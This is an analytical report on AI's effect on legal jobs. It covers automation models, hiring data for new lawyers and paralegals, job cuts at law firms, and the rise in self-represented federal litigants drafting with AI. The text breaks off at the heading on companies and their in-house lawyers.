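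For lawyers, the obvious new task is supervising AI. The simple formula already accounts for this, because s is the share of hours saved after supervision. If a tool removes half the hours on a matter and supervision adds back a fifth of the original hours, s is 0.3. Supervision reduces the loss of work, but total hours can't rise unless demand does. Firms might also give some of the new tasks, such as testing the software, to people who are not lawyers.

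The work that AI leaves to lawyers may be harder than average. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) warns that a high success rate on routine cases is a poor measure of the labour saved, because the exceptions may take up most of the time. Suppose AI can handle 80 of 100 leases, but the other 20 account for half the hours. The firm then saves at most half the hours, minus any time spent checking the 80.

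Junior lawyers have less protection from job losses than partners. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) separates tasks that produce work from tasks that judge whether the work is good enough. In its example, a 10% fall in the labour needed to produce work cuts total labour by 7.5% in one occupation but 5.7% in another, because people in the second spend more of their time judging. Junior associates mostly search, read and draft, so they resemble the first occupation.

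### Does AI take the easy part or the expert part?

Automating similar tasks in two occupations can affect them in opposite ways. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Computers took over the routine work of both after 1980.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Workers in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
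| Real hourly pay in 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Computers took over the simpler parts of accounting clerks' work, such as basic bookkeeping, and left the problem-solving. Fewer people could do what remained, so pay rose and employment fell. Inventory clerks lost the more demanding parts of their work and kept tasks such as counting and stocking. More people could do the job, so employment rose and pay fell. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations. They also found that occupations which lost more tasks than they gained tended to shrink, however difficult those tasks were.

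If AI mainly automates document review and first drafts, the legal profession would become smaller, better paid and harder to enter, as happened with accounting clerks. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, say that such automation "winnows out less expert workers". If AI takes over legal analysis instead, people with less training might do the remaining work, although licensing rules may stop them from practising. Students using a reasoning model have already improved their analysis in some tasks, so it is possible that AI will take over this work.

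The theory's assumption that the elasticity of demand is above 1 is a weak point that matters for lawyers. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen for another reason, which is that each clerk could do more and employers had no use for the extra work. The evidence since ChatGPT also points partly the other way. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* reports that, in Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of job postings in 39 countries, postings fell by an average of 6.1% in highly exposed occupations. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), the same research found that only automation which lowers the expertise a job requires predicts job loss, whereas Autor and Thompson found that such occupations grew. The two results may be compatible, since employers can stop advertising within months, while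 less qualified workers take years to move into an occupation.

### Jobs in which every part has to be good

A purchase agreement with excellent warranties is still a bad agreement if it names the wrong seller. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a model in which one mistake can ruin the whole product, and named it after the O-ring, the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the model to a worker with a fixed amount of time. They multiply the quality of all the tasks together to get the value of the work, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and make the whole more valuable.

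Suppose an associate spends ten hours each on research, document review, drafting and negotiation, and does each task at a quality of 1. The value of the work is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. AI then takes over the research and review at a quality of 0.8, which leaves the associate 20 hours each for drafting and negotiation. If quality rises in proportion to time, as in the version of the model that Imas sets out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, those two tasks each reach a quality of 2, and the value rises to 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 × 2 = 2.56. The value would fall back to 1 if the AI's quality on both of its tasks were 0.5, half the associate's original level.

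The assumption that work improves in proportion to the time spent on it is generous, because a second day on the same clause rarely makes it twice as good. Still, the argument gives a reason to distrust job forecasts based on task exposure. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure measures overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another, and that pay can rise when only some tasks are automated. Even if lawyers become more valuable, Imas points out that whether their number grows still depends on how much more legal work clients buy.

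The argument is weaker for jobs made up of only a few tasks. Imas expects firms to invest most in automating these jobs, because automating the last task saves a whole salary. By this reasoning, a contract lawyer hired only to review documents is more at risk than a senior associate who takes instructions, negotiates and supervises.

Much also depends on whether a firm can split the tasks between people, or between people and machines. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on a job depends largely on how much is lost by splitting it. Doing one task can make a worker better at another. An associate who reads the leases, for example, learns which warranties to fight for. *Workflows and Automation* shows that in such cases workers may go on doing tasks that a machine could do, so automating the first few tasks changes little.

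Law firms have already split much of their work by rank. Juniors read the documents and partners negotiate, so automating the reading removes much of the junior's job but frees little of the partner's time. Gans (2026) reaches a similar theoretical result in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, where the links between tasks can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert job that included the automated tasks.

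### What if agents do the whole sequence?

All these arguments assume that AI takes some tasks and leaves the rest to people. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* argues that AI agents, which can work through many steps towards a goal, undermine that assumption. An agent can search for cases, draft a memo, check its citations and revise it to suit the partner. In doing so, it also decides what to research first and fits the pieces together, which is the work that might otherwise protect a paralegal's job when AI can do 80% of its tasks. The paper also imagines one person catching the errors of fifty bookkeeping agents. An employer with that option would be more likely to cut the role than to redesign it around the leftover tasks.

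*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) explains why a firm might give AI a whole sequence of tasks. In its model, a person checks only the last output of a chain of AI steps, so a longer chain takes no longer to check but is more likely to contain an error. Suppose a job has three steps that each take two hours by hand, and every check takes an hour. Checking each step takes three hours in total, plus two hours for a lawyer to redo each step that fails. Checking only the final output takes one hour, but if it fails, the lawyer spends six hours redoing the whole job.

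| Chance that AI gets each step right | Check every step | Check only the end |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.8 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 3.6 hours | 2.6 hours |

The job takes six hours by hand. At 70% reliability it makes little difference how the lawyer checks, but at 90% the chain is clearly better. A modest improvement in AI can therefore suddenly change how a firm works. A chain can even include a step that a person does better, because stopping for that person takes more time than dealing with the occasional mistake. Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in existing use. AI tends to perform consecutive steps, and is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones.

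The best reply to the objection is that, in law, checking often takes more effort when AI has done more of the work. Demirer and colleagues assume the effort stays the same, but confirming that a memo missed no clause can mean rereading the leases. Checking then grows with the number of steps AI does in a row, and much of the saving disappears. Agents are also still unreliable, and even the best one fails most of Harvey's private test tasks.

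The other reply is that somebody has to be responsible for the work. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* partly accounts for this by reducing its coverage score by 30% for tasks that carry legal liability or fiduciary duty (a duty to put the client's interests first) and by 25% for tasks such as negotiation. Its forecast for 2030 still puts judges among the most exposed occupations, although a court can't simply hand a judgment to software. The paper identifies the tasks that qualify for a reduction by searching for keywords in job descriptions, which misses many of them. Its scores combine estimates of AI's abilities with assumed rates of adoption and do not measure job losses.

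Responsibility guarantees that a lawyer stays involved, but it doesn't determine how many lawyers are needed. If agents became good enough for one hour of checking to replace seven hours of work, total hours would fall by 62% at ε = 0.5 and grow to more than 2.5 times their old level at ε = 1.5. Assuming a constant elasticity is unreliable over a price cut that large, but the gap between the two results shows that clients' response to lower prices would matter much more as AI improved.

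## Have lawyers and legal staff lost jobs so far?

More people work in American legal services than ever before, so AI has not yet caused a visible net loss of jobs there. Particular groups could still have lost jobs. Law firms have hired fewer new graduates, and some have announced cuts among paralegals or business services staff. The quality of the evidence varies, from a nearly complete count of American law graduates to recruiters' own tallies of vacancies.

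### All legal employment

Legal services had 1,251,200 jobs in October 2026, seasonally adjusted (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). This was a record and 22,800 more than a year earlier, according to Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October*. Legal jobs grew by 1.9% over the year, compared with 0.6% for jobs in the whole economy, while accounting jobs hardly changed.

The growth began well before 2026. Figures in ABA Journal's *Legal sector adds 8,400 jobs over 3-month period* imply about 1,180,100 legal jobs in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The October 2026 total is 6% higher, though the comparison is rough because the Bureau has since revised its older figures. There have been a few weak months, including March 2026, when the sector lost some jobs that it regained in April, according to Mehta's *Legal Jobs by the Numbers So Far in 2026* (2026). In June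 it added 5,100 jobs, the largest monthly rise in more than two years, according to TaxProf Blog's *Continued Growth in Legal Sector* (2026).

The October figure is preliminary. The government lowered its estimates for September and October by 78,000 jobs across the economy, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Revisions could also change the legal total, but they would have to be very large to erase a year's growth.

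A bigger problem is that the total counts lawyers and support staff together. If firms had shed 20,000 secretaries and paralegals over the year and hired 42,800 lawyers, the total would still have risen by 22,800. It also leaves out self-employed lawyers and counts those employed by companies and governments under other industries. The figure doesn't show how many people firms would have hired without AI, either. If clients bought 5% more legal work while legal jobs grew by 1.9%, each worker would be producing about 3% more, and AI might account for some of that increase.

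### New graduates

The best figures on junior lawyers come from NALP, which asks American law schools what their graduates are doing about ten months after they finish. Gray and Taylor (2026) report in *Jobs & JDs Employment for the Class of 2025* that 92.8% of graduates whose status was known had jobs, the second-highest rate on record, but that the number with jobs fell by about 2,700.

| | Class of 2024 | Class of 2025 | Change |
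|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 38,937 | 36,206 | −7.0% |
| Graduates with jobs | 35,335 | 32,619 | −7.7% |
| Employment rate | 93.4% | 92.8% | −0.6 points |
| Jobs in private practice | 20,810 | 19,869 | −4.5% |
| Jobs at firms with more than 500 lawyers | about 7,130 | 6,588 | −7.5% |
| Federal government jobs, excluding clerkships | 1,099 | 692 | −37.0% |

The employment rate barely moved because the class shrank almost as fast as the number of jobs. If the class had been as large as the year before, the same 32,619 jobs would have employed only about 86% of graduates.

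That calculation probably makes the job market look worse than it was. NALP counts graduates who found work, so a smaller class will produce fewer hires even if employers want as many people as before. If hiring had fallen in line with the size of the class, about 32,860 graduates would have had jobs, only 240 more than actually did. The fall in demand for new lawyers was between 240 and 2,700 jobs, and the total alone isn't enough to narrow that range.

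The largest firms are more informative because they pay the highest salaries and rarely struggle to fill their places, so their 7.5% cut in graduate hiring is more likely to reflect a choice than a shortage of applicants. It was their first cut since the class of 2014, and they still hired two-thirds more graduates than the 3,950 or so they hired from that class.

Graduates who found work do not seem to have settled for worse jobs. A record 84.6% of the class took jobs that require or anticipate a licence to practise, and only 6.7% of those with jobs were looking for another, the lowest share NALP has recorded. The median salary in private practice fell by 3.1% to $155,000, but Gray and Taylor attribute this to changes in which firms hired graduates. Salaries held steady or rose at firms of most sizes.

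#### Why did firms and agencies hire fewer graduates?

AI can't explain much of the fall outside law firms. Government, public interest organisations and judges account for about 1,440 of the 2,700-job drop. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze federal hiring, and agencies withdrew job offers. Their Honors Programs, which are competitive entry programmes for new lawyers, took on 50 graduates, down from 317 the year before. The administration also ended contracts with hundreds of non-profit organisations, some of which then hired fewer lawyers or closed. In Washington, where federal agencies and large firms dominate the market, 157 of the 265 jobs lost were federal.

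Private practice lost about 940 jobs. One explanation is that firms had overhired during the post-pandemic boom. Competition for new lawyers pushed the median starting salary in private practice up by 25.5% between the classes of 2021 and 2023, and the class of 2024 took a record number of law firm jobs, so some decline was likely to follow even without AI.

The timing is also evidence against AI as the main cause. Large firms recruit mostly through summer associate programmes, in which students work at the firm before their final year of law school. The class of 2025 did this in the summer of 2024, and firms had generally chosen them in 2023. GPT-4 came out in March of that year, so a firm that cut places because of AI would have been acting on a forecast of its effects. Firms could still have withheld job offers at the end of the summer, but they had already fixed the number of places.

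AI is a more plausible influence on later classes. Large firms took fewer summer associates again in 2025, which will probably mean fewer jobs for the class of 2026. In Australia, the firm MinterEllison has announced a smaller graduate intake. Firms in general still want lawyers, however. *Kirkland leads for data centre recruitment* (Peacock, 2026) reports that American firms' recruitment of experienced lawyers from rivals reached a new peak in 2026.

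Gray leaves open whether the fall is a temporary correction or the start of a lasting change driven at least partly by generative AI. Entry-level hiring shrank by similar amounts in 2010, after the financial crisis, and in 2015, when firms were responding to new technology and cheaper competitors. Gray also sees the share of graduates going into business, now at its lowest in 35 years, as a possible sign of structural change. But business had already lost its usual place as the second-largest employer of graduates by the class of 2019, so that decline began well before ChatGPT.

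### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most widely discussed evidence that AI is already hurting young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The paper follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. It matches each job title to an occupation and sorts the occupations into five groups by how much AI could speed up their tasks.

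They then compared workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations. Among those aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. More experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

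This gap seems to have opened because employers hired fewer young people. Departures don't explain it, because young people in highly exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, and this decline was no smaller than the one among young people in the least exposed work. Base pay changed little, though the records leave out bonuses.

Two results make AI a more plausible cause. The fall is largest in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, with no similar pattern where they mostly use it for help with their own work. The gap also remains after excluding technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in software hiring does not fully explain it.

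#### How much of the 19% is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe changes in the labour market and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Education is the main difficulty in isolating that effect, because exposed occupations employ more graduates and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. Employment of young workers grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to 9 points. In the sample that starts in 2021, the estimate falls to 6 points and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

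However, controlling for education may hide part of the effect being measured. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, it would affect educated workers most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the results with and without the control as the two ends of a range.

Another difficulty is that the gap began to change before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and then lost ground, which fits the earlier finding that their unemployment risk was already rising before November 2022. Their relative position has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain, but the other 17 took them below their 2018–19 position, so a return to normal can't explain the whole fall.

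The pattern is also much weaker in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The margin of error for the smaller gap included zero. ADP's records over-represent large firms and exposed occupations, so the 19% figure may describe large employers better than the country as a whole.

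#### Do the payroll data apply to lawyers?

The 19% figure is weak evidence about new lawyers because most start work at 25 or later, so few spend long in that age group. The next group, ages 26 to 30, is a better match. In the main sample, employment in that group grew by 4.8 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, which is within the margin of error. In the sample that starts in 2021, the gap was 7.4 points. Neither gap is distinguishable from zero after controlling for education.

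It's also unclear whether lawyers count as exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe lawyers, therapists and sales managers as people who can work from home but have relatively low AI exposure because their work requires human interaction. The newer index by Mouchel and colleagues rates legal occupations as considerably more exposed than an older index did. These rankings can determine whether an occupation's young workers are placed in the exposed group or the comparison group.

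The figures for law only partly fit the payroll findings. As the study's pattern would suggest, total legal employment is rising and large firms are hiring fewer beginners. But the employment rate for new lawyers is close to its record high, and the causes of the fall in hiring are at least as uncertain as in the payroll data.

### Paralegals

Paralegals should be more vulnerable than lawyers because more of their work is exposed to AI and many start work straight after college. But there is less good evidence about them than about new lawyers. No annual count like NALP's covers them, and the monthly jobs total for legal services does not separate them from lawyers.

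The London-based firm Freshfields has announced cuts among its paralegals, but one firm's decision doesn't show how common such cuts are. Other firms may be hiring paralegals, some of them to check what AI produces.

Recruiters' vacancy counts seem to offer a wider view, including a reported 60% fall in vacancies for paralegals in the UK. Vacancies can fall that much while the number of jobs falls much less, or not at all. In a country with 1,000 paralegals, 200 might leave each year and be replaced. If employers advertise only 80 vacancies instead of 200, and 200 people still leave, the number of paralegals falls to 880, a drop of 12%. If the weak market means that only 80 people leave, the number stays at 1,000 and nobody has lost a job, but becoming a paralegal is still much harder.

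This second possibility is realistic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that both hiring and departures in the United States have fallen since 2022 across age groups and levels of AI exposure. A market like that hurts beginners most because they need someone to hire them.

Vacancy counts have other weaknesses. A recruiter sees only the jobs that employers send to it or advertise where it looks. Employers may switch to a rival website, hire through their own staff or advertise the same job twice. A comparison with 2022 starts from an unusually busy year. AI can also distort the count by making advertisements so easy to write that employers post jobs they have little intention of filling. A fall of 60% is large enough to deserve attention, but to show that AI caused it, recruiters would need evidence that paralegal vacancies fell much more than vacancies for similar office jobs with little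 exposure to AI.

### Business services staff

The clearest announcements of job losses involve staff other than lawyers. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Clifford Chance, one of London's largest law firms, planned to cut about 50 jobs, roughly a tenth of its London business services jobs. The reasons included greater use of AI, lower demand for some services, and a shift of work to offices in countries such as Poland and India.

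The international law firm Baker McKenzie announced larger cuts in February 2026. Press reports put the number at 600 to 1,000 business services jobs worldwide. The firm said it had reviewed how it worked, including its use of AI, and wanted to become more efficient and invest in the roles that best served its clients.

These jobs are easier to cut than legal jobs. Firms usually charge clients for a paralegal's time but not for an accounts clerk's, so a tool that halves the clerk's hours raises profit immediately. None of this work requires a license, and much of it resembles work that other industries have been automating for years.

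The payroll data give some support to this concern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues class office clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists as relatively highly exposed to AI. Among occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have a college degree, employment grew in the least exposed and shrank in the most exposed, and the gap extended to workers aged up to 30. They suggest that experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates. If that is right, a legal secretary with five years' experience is at greater risk of losing work than an equally experienced associate.

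### Is AI a convenient excuse?

Critics of such announcements suspect that firms blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice sometimes called AI washing. When clients have less work for a firm's staff, blaming AI makes job cuts look like progress rather than failure. It also advertises the firm's use of AI to clients who want cheaper work.

But a law firm also has a reason to say as little as possible about AI. If it tells clients that software now does the work of 50 people, they may ask why their bills haven't fallen. Staff may also resist tools they expect to eliminate their jobs. So firms probably never announce some AI-related cuts, particularly when they make them by not replacing people who leave.

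Clifford Chance's explanation is more believable than one that mentioned only AI, but it is harder to use as evidence of AI's effect on jobs. Suppose a firm closes 50 support jobs in London and opens 30 similar ones in Warsaw. Software can have replaced at most 20 of the London jobs, and fewer if demand for the work also fell. A headline that attributed all 50 losses to AI would overstate its effect by a factor of at least 2.5.

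A firm may also cut jobs because it expects AI to do the work soon. AI is then a cause of the cuts even though it hasn't replaced anyone yet, and the firm might later have to rehire. Expectations matter especially for graduate intakes, which firms fix years ahead. The legal benchmarks don't help much here, since they cover drafting, research and document review but not tasks such as answering a colleague's question about a late expense claim.

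### What separates an AI effect from other causes?

Offshoring, high interest rates, mergers and a correction after a hiring boom can all reduce the number of jobs at a firm. Each should leave evidence that AI would not.

| Cause | What else should happen |
|---|---|
| AI | Hours spent on the affected tasks fall in every office, including the cheaper ones, and firms that use AI heavily cut more than similar firms that don't |
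| Offshoring | Similar jobs appear in another country or at an outside supplier |
| Interest rates | Cuts are largest in work that depends on borrowing, such as company acquisitions, and hiring recovers when rates fall |
| Consolidation | Cuts follow a merger and fall on departments that both firms had |
| Hiring correction | Firms that expanded most cut most, and hiring settles near its earlier level |

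Offshoring is the easiest explanation to check, because a firm knows how many people do each kind of work in each office. It would need to publish worldwide figures by department, since London figures alone don't show whether a job moved or disappeared. Offshoring and automation can also work together, because invoicing, for example, is easier to automate once a firm has moved it to one office with one set of procedures.

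Interest rates are harder to rule out because they began rising in March 2022, only months before ChatGPT appeared. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the gap for the youngest workers shrank only from 17.9 points to 17.8. The gap also kept growing after rates stabilised and began to fall. This is fairly strong evidence against interest rates as the main cause. However, their measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss the effect on lawyers who work on acquisitions.

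Mergers can distort the hiring statistics as well as reduce jobs. When two firms of 300 lawyers merge, NALP counts their new graduates in its category for firms with more than 500 lawyers, even if total hiring hasn't risen. Gray and Taylor note that mergers have been frequent. If more firms joined the top category than left it, hiring at firms that were already that large may have fallen by more than 7.5%. A study that followed the same firms over time would avoid this problem.

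The most direct test would compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that didn't. Even this could mislead, because firms don't adopt AI at random. A firm that is short of work may both buy AI and cut staff to save money, while a fast-growing firm may buy AI because it can't hire quickly enough. Researchers would also need to know how many hours each rank spends on a typical matter before and after a firm adopts AI, which they could get from billing records if firms were willing to share them.

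The next few graduating classes will help show whether AI is reducing the hiring of new lawyers. The classes of 2027 and 2028 are larger, so a shrinking number of graduates will no longer hide a fall in hiring, and large firms will have chosen many of their recruits after AI tools became common. If the largest firms keep hiring fewer graduates while their revenue and their recruitment of experienced lawyers keep growing, a correction after the boom will be a much less convincing explanation for the decline.

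## Are clients using AI instead of lawyers?

Clients can move work away from a law firm long before it cuts any jobs, by doing the work themselves, giving it to lawyers on their own payroll, or sending it to a cheaper firm. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, a November 2026 paper by Liu Zhang, Mark Esposito and Isabel Yang, looks at all three options in the United States. It finds a sharp rise in people going to court without lawyers, no clear shift of lawyers into in-house jobs, and faster growth in demand at cheaper firms than at the most expensive ones. Zhang, Esposito and Yang work for micro1, which makes legal AI benchmarks. The paper cites some of those benchmarks, but its figures on courts, employment and law firm revenue don't depend on them.

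### People who go to court alone

Excluding cases brought by prisoners, between 9.5% and 12.1% of US federal civil cases from fiscal 2005 to 2022 had at least one party without a lawyer. The share was 11.6% in 2022 and 11.4% in 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases grew by 86%, from 22,234 in 2022 to 41,377 in 2025.

AI could cause such a rise by making it easier to write legal documents. In the model Zhang and colleagues use, someone with a legal claim can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or drop the matter. Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person acting alone wins 20% of the time and puts in effort worth $3,000. Dropping the matter is then the best choice for claims below $15,000, going alone is best for claims between $15,000 and $17,500, and hiring a lawyer is best for larger claims.

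If AI cuts the effort to $1,000, suing without a lawyer becomes the best choice for any claim between $5,000 and $22,500. People with claims of $5,000 to $15,000 would otherwise have done nothing, so lawyers lose no fees when these people sue. People with claims of $17,500 to $22,500 would have hired a lawyer. The rise in self-representation includes both groups, but only the second group are lost clients.

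#### The comparison with prisoners

Self-representation could also have risen for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a change in court fees or in how clerks record cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal districts. Prisoners generally have little access to chatbots, but any change that affects everyone using a court should affect them too. Using a method called difference-in-differences, the researchers subtract the change in the self-represented share of prisoners' petitions from the change in the self-represented share of ordinary cases.

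Relative to prisoners' petitions, self-representation in ordinary cases had risen by an estimated 0.3 percentage points by 2023, 1.5 by 2024 and 6.6 by 2025. The gap between the two groups was already narrowing before ChatGPT, because self-representation among prisoners, though much higher, was falling by about 0.2 points a year. Removing that earlier trend lowers the 2025 estimate to 5.7 points.

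Prisoners are an imperfect comparison group. About nine in ten already represent themselves, so a recession that made lawyers unaffordable could raise the self-represented share among everyone else and leave the prisoners' share almost unchanged. Only 5.2 of the 6.6 points come from the rise in ordinary cases, and the rest comes from a fall in the prisoners' share. The timing fits the spread of ChatGPT, which grew from roughly 40 million weekly users in fiscal 2023 to 490 million in 2025, but other things also changed gradually over those years.

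#### Which kinds of case rose most?

The table shows the percentage of plaintiffs without a lawyer in several kinds of federal case.

| Type of case | Average, 2010–22 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26.1 | 38.5 |
| Other claims under federal statutes | 11.2 | 21.5 |
| Real property | 20.2 | 24.7 |
| Contract | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Intellectual property | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Social security | 6.4 | 4.0 |

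Self-representation rose most where the plaintiff has to write a complaint from scratch. A person suing over a civil rights violation must explain what happened and which law it broke, and a chatbot can help with both. Social Security claimants had less reason to represent themselves because representatives with capped fees handle most of their appeals. Small claims in California, which start with a one-page form, show no rise. Self-representation in intellectual property hardly changed, perhaps because patent cases need expert evidence as well as plenty of writing.

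AI doesn't explain every increase in self-representation. In immigration cases, the self-represented share rose by about 17 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, largely because detainees filed petitions during the government's enforcement campaign.

### Did AI cause the rise?

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) also reports a share of 16.8%, but it uses much the same court records, so this is not independent confirmation. Its main addition is a breakdown by which side lacks a lawyer. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015 to 2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while cases with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The number of self-represented cases exceeded its pre-ChatGPT peak in all but six states, which makes a purely local cause unlikely.

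They also ran 1,600 federal complaints through software that detects AI-generated text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample included complaints by lawyers and probably underrepresented complaints by people without lawyers.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that economic hardship and politics could explain the rise. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. It also notes that federal agencies stopped bringing many of the cases that used to protect consumers and civil rights, so individuals may have had to sue for themselves.

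Hardship doesn't fit the figures well as the main cause. If more people were unable to afford a defence, more defendants should have appeared without a lawyer, but fewer did. Federal courts are a limited test of this, though, since state courts handle most debt cases. The recent rise, 86% in three years, is also much faster than the one around the Great Recession, which began in 2007. Georgetown Law puts that earlier increase in self-represented filings at 42% between 2008 and 2012. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts puts it at nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, according to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

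The retreat of federal agencies better explains part of the rise in 2025, but it can't explain the jump from 11.4% to 14.5% in fiscal 2024, which ended before the Trump administration took office.

Georgetown Law is also right that AI detectors make mistakes, and that the main test of this one did not use legal text. But the detector flagged only one of the 800 older complaints, so it does not often mistake legal prose for AI writing. AI probably caused much of the rise, although none of these studies shows how much. Law360 Pulse quotes Tashea as saying that nobody has established whether AI is "driving litigation that otherwise would not have come to court".

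### How do these cases end?

Most self-represented plaintiffs lose, as they did before AI. They lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Among cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found that judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards, settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%.

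*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that self-represented complaints fared worse in court when they looked AI-written. The study scored 12,842 complaints on features such as vocabulary and variation in sentence length. Among recent complaints that did not use a standard court form, courts dismissed 61.1% of those flagged as looking AI-written and 53.6% of the others. About 48% of the flagged cases ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39% of the rest. Flagged complaints also won less often (6.4% against 8.4%), but so few cases reached a clear judgment that the difference may be due to chance.

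The two studies are compatible. After allowing for older complaints that happened to score highly, Cohen-Sasson estimates that about 14% of recent complaints of this kind show signs of AI drafting. If those complaints are 7.5 percentage points more likely to be dismissed, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point (0.14 × 7.5), which is hard to see in the totals.

Flagged complaints cite more law than the others, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4, but a federal complaint mainly needs facts that make the claim plausible. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may also lead people to file weaker cases, both by removing the effort that used to discourage them and by agreeing that they have a good claim when a lawyer might have told them not to sue. The results leave out pending cases, and the style test will miss people who used a chatbot only for research or light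 editing.

More people now get something from going to court, even though the odds haven't changed. In Shah and Levy's data, settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, but court records don't show how much the plaintiffs received.

### Lost clients or people who would have had no lawyer?

The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States, reports that 92% of the substantial civil legal needs of low-income Americans go unmet, according to *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (Colbert, 2026). About two-thirds of Americans face some kind of legal conflict over four years, according to a 2021 survey cited in *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026).

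These figures do not measure latent demand for paid legal work. Someone who needs help with an eviction may be unable to pay even a much lower fee, and someone else may not realise that their problem is a legal one. If a chatbot helps either of them go to court alone, it meets the need without creating paid work for a lawyer on their side.

Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, used AI after failing to find a lawyer, so lawyers did not lose him as a client. He wanted to sue four universities that had rejected his son, and approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, but none took the cases. Zhong and his son then drafted the complaints with AI, according to Law360 Pulse, and have partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits.

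Filing counts suggest that many other self-represented litigants are also new to the courts, but the result depends partly on the starting year. Zhang and colleagues find that cases in which every party had a lawyer rose by 21% between 2022 and 2025, but were still 3% below their 2019 level. Cohen-Sasson finds that average quarterly filings by self-represented plaintiffs rose by 2,271 after ChatGPT's release, while represented filings fell by 1,017. If all the lost represented cases had become self-represented ones, they would account for 45% of the increase. The true share could be lower, because represented filings in one large category were already falling before ChatGPT. Shah and Levy point out that it could also be higher, if new clients replaced some of those who left.

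Other evidence points towards new litigants. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of the flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in it before, compared with 70% of the others. The new litigants do not seem to be mainly the poorest people, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs who asked for a court fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Household spending on legal services has not fallen. After inflation, it was 12.1% above its 2010–19 trend in 2025, although it had already moved well above that trend in 2021.

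People who sue without a lawyer can also create work for the defendant's lawyer, as Mabry's argument about disputes suggests. Colbert noticed the surge while working at a defence firm in Minneapolis. Shah and Levy found that before ChatGPT, self-represented cases averaged 16.9 entries on the court's record in their first 180 days, compared with 23.3 in the second quarter of 2025. Someone has to read and answer many of those filings. But many cases end before the defendant has to respond, and these create less work for lawyers.

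There is less evidence from outside the US federal courts. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of civil suits, excluding debt collection cases, filed in two California counties in 2026. In Australia, the Federal Court assigned 861 proceedings brought by self-represented people to judges in 2025–26, up from 477 a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) notes that the court's figures do not link the rise to AI.

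### Companies and their own lawyers

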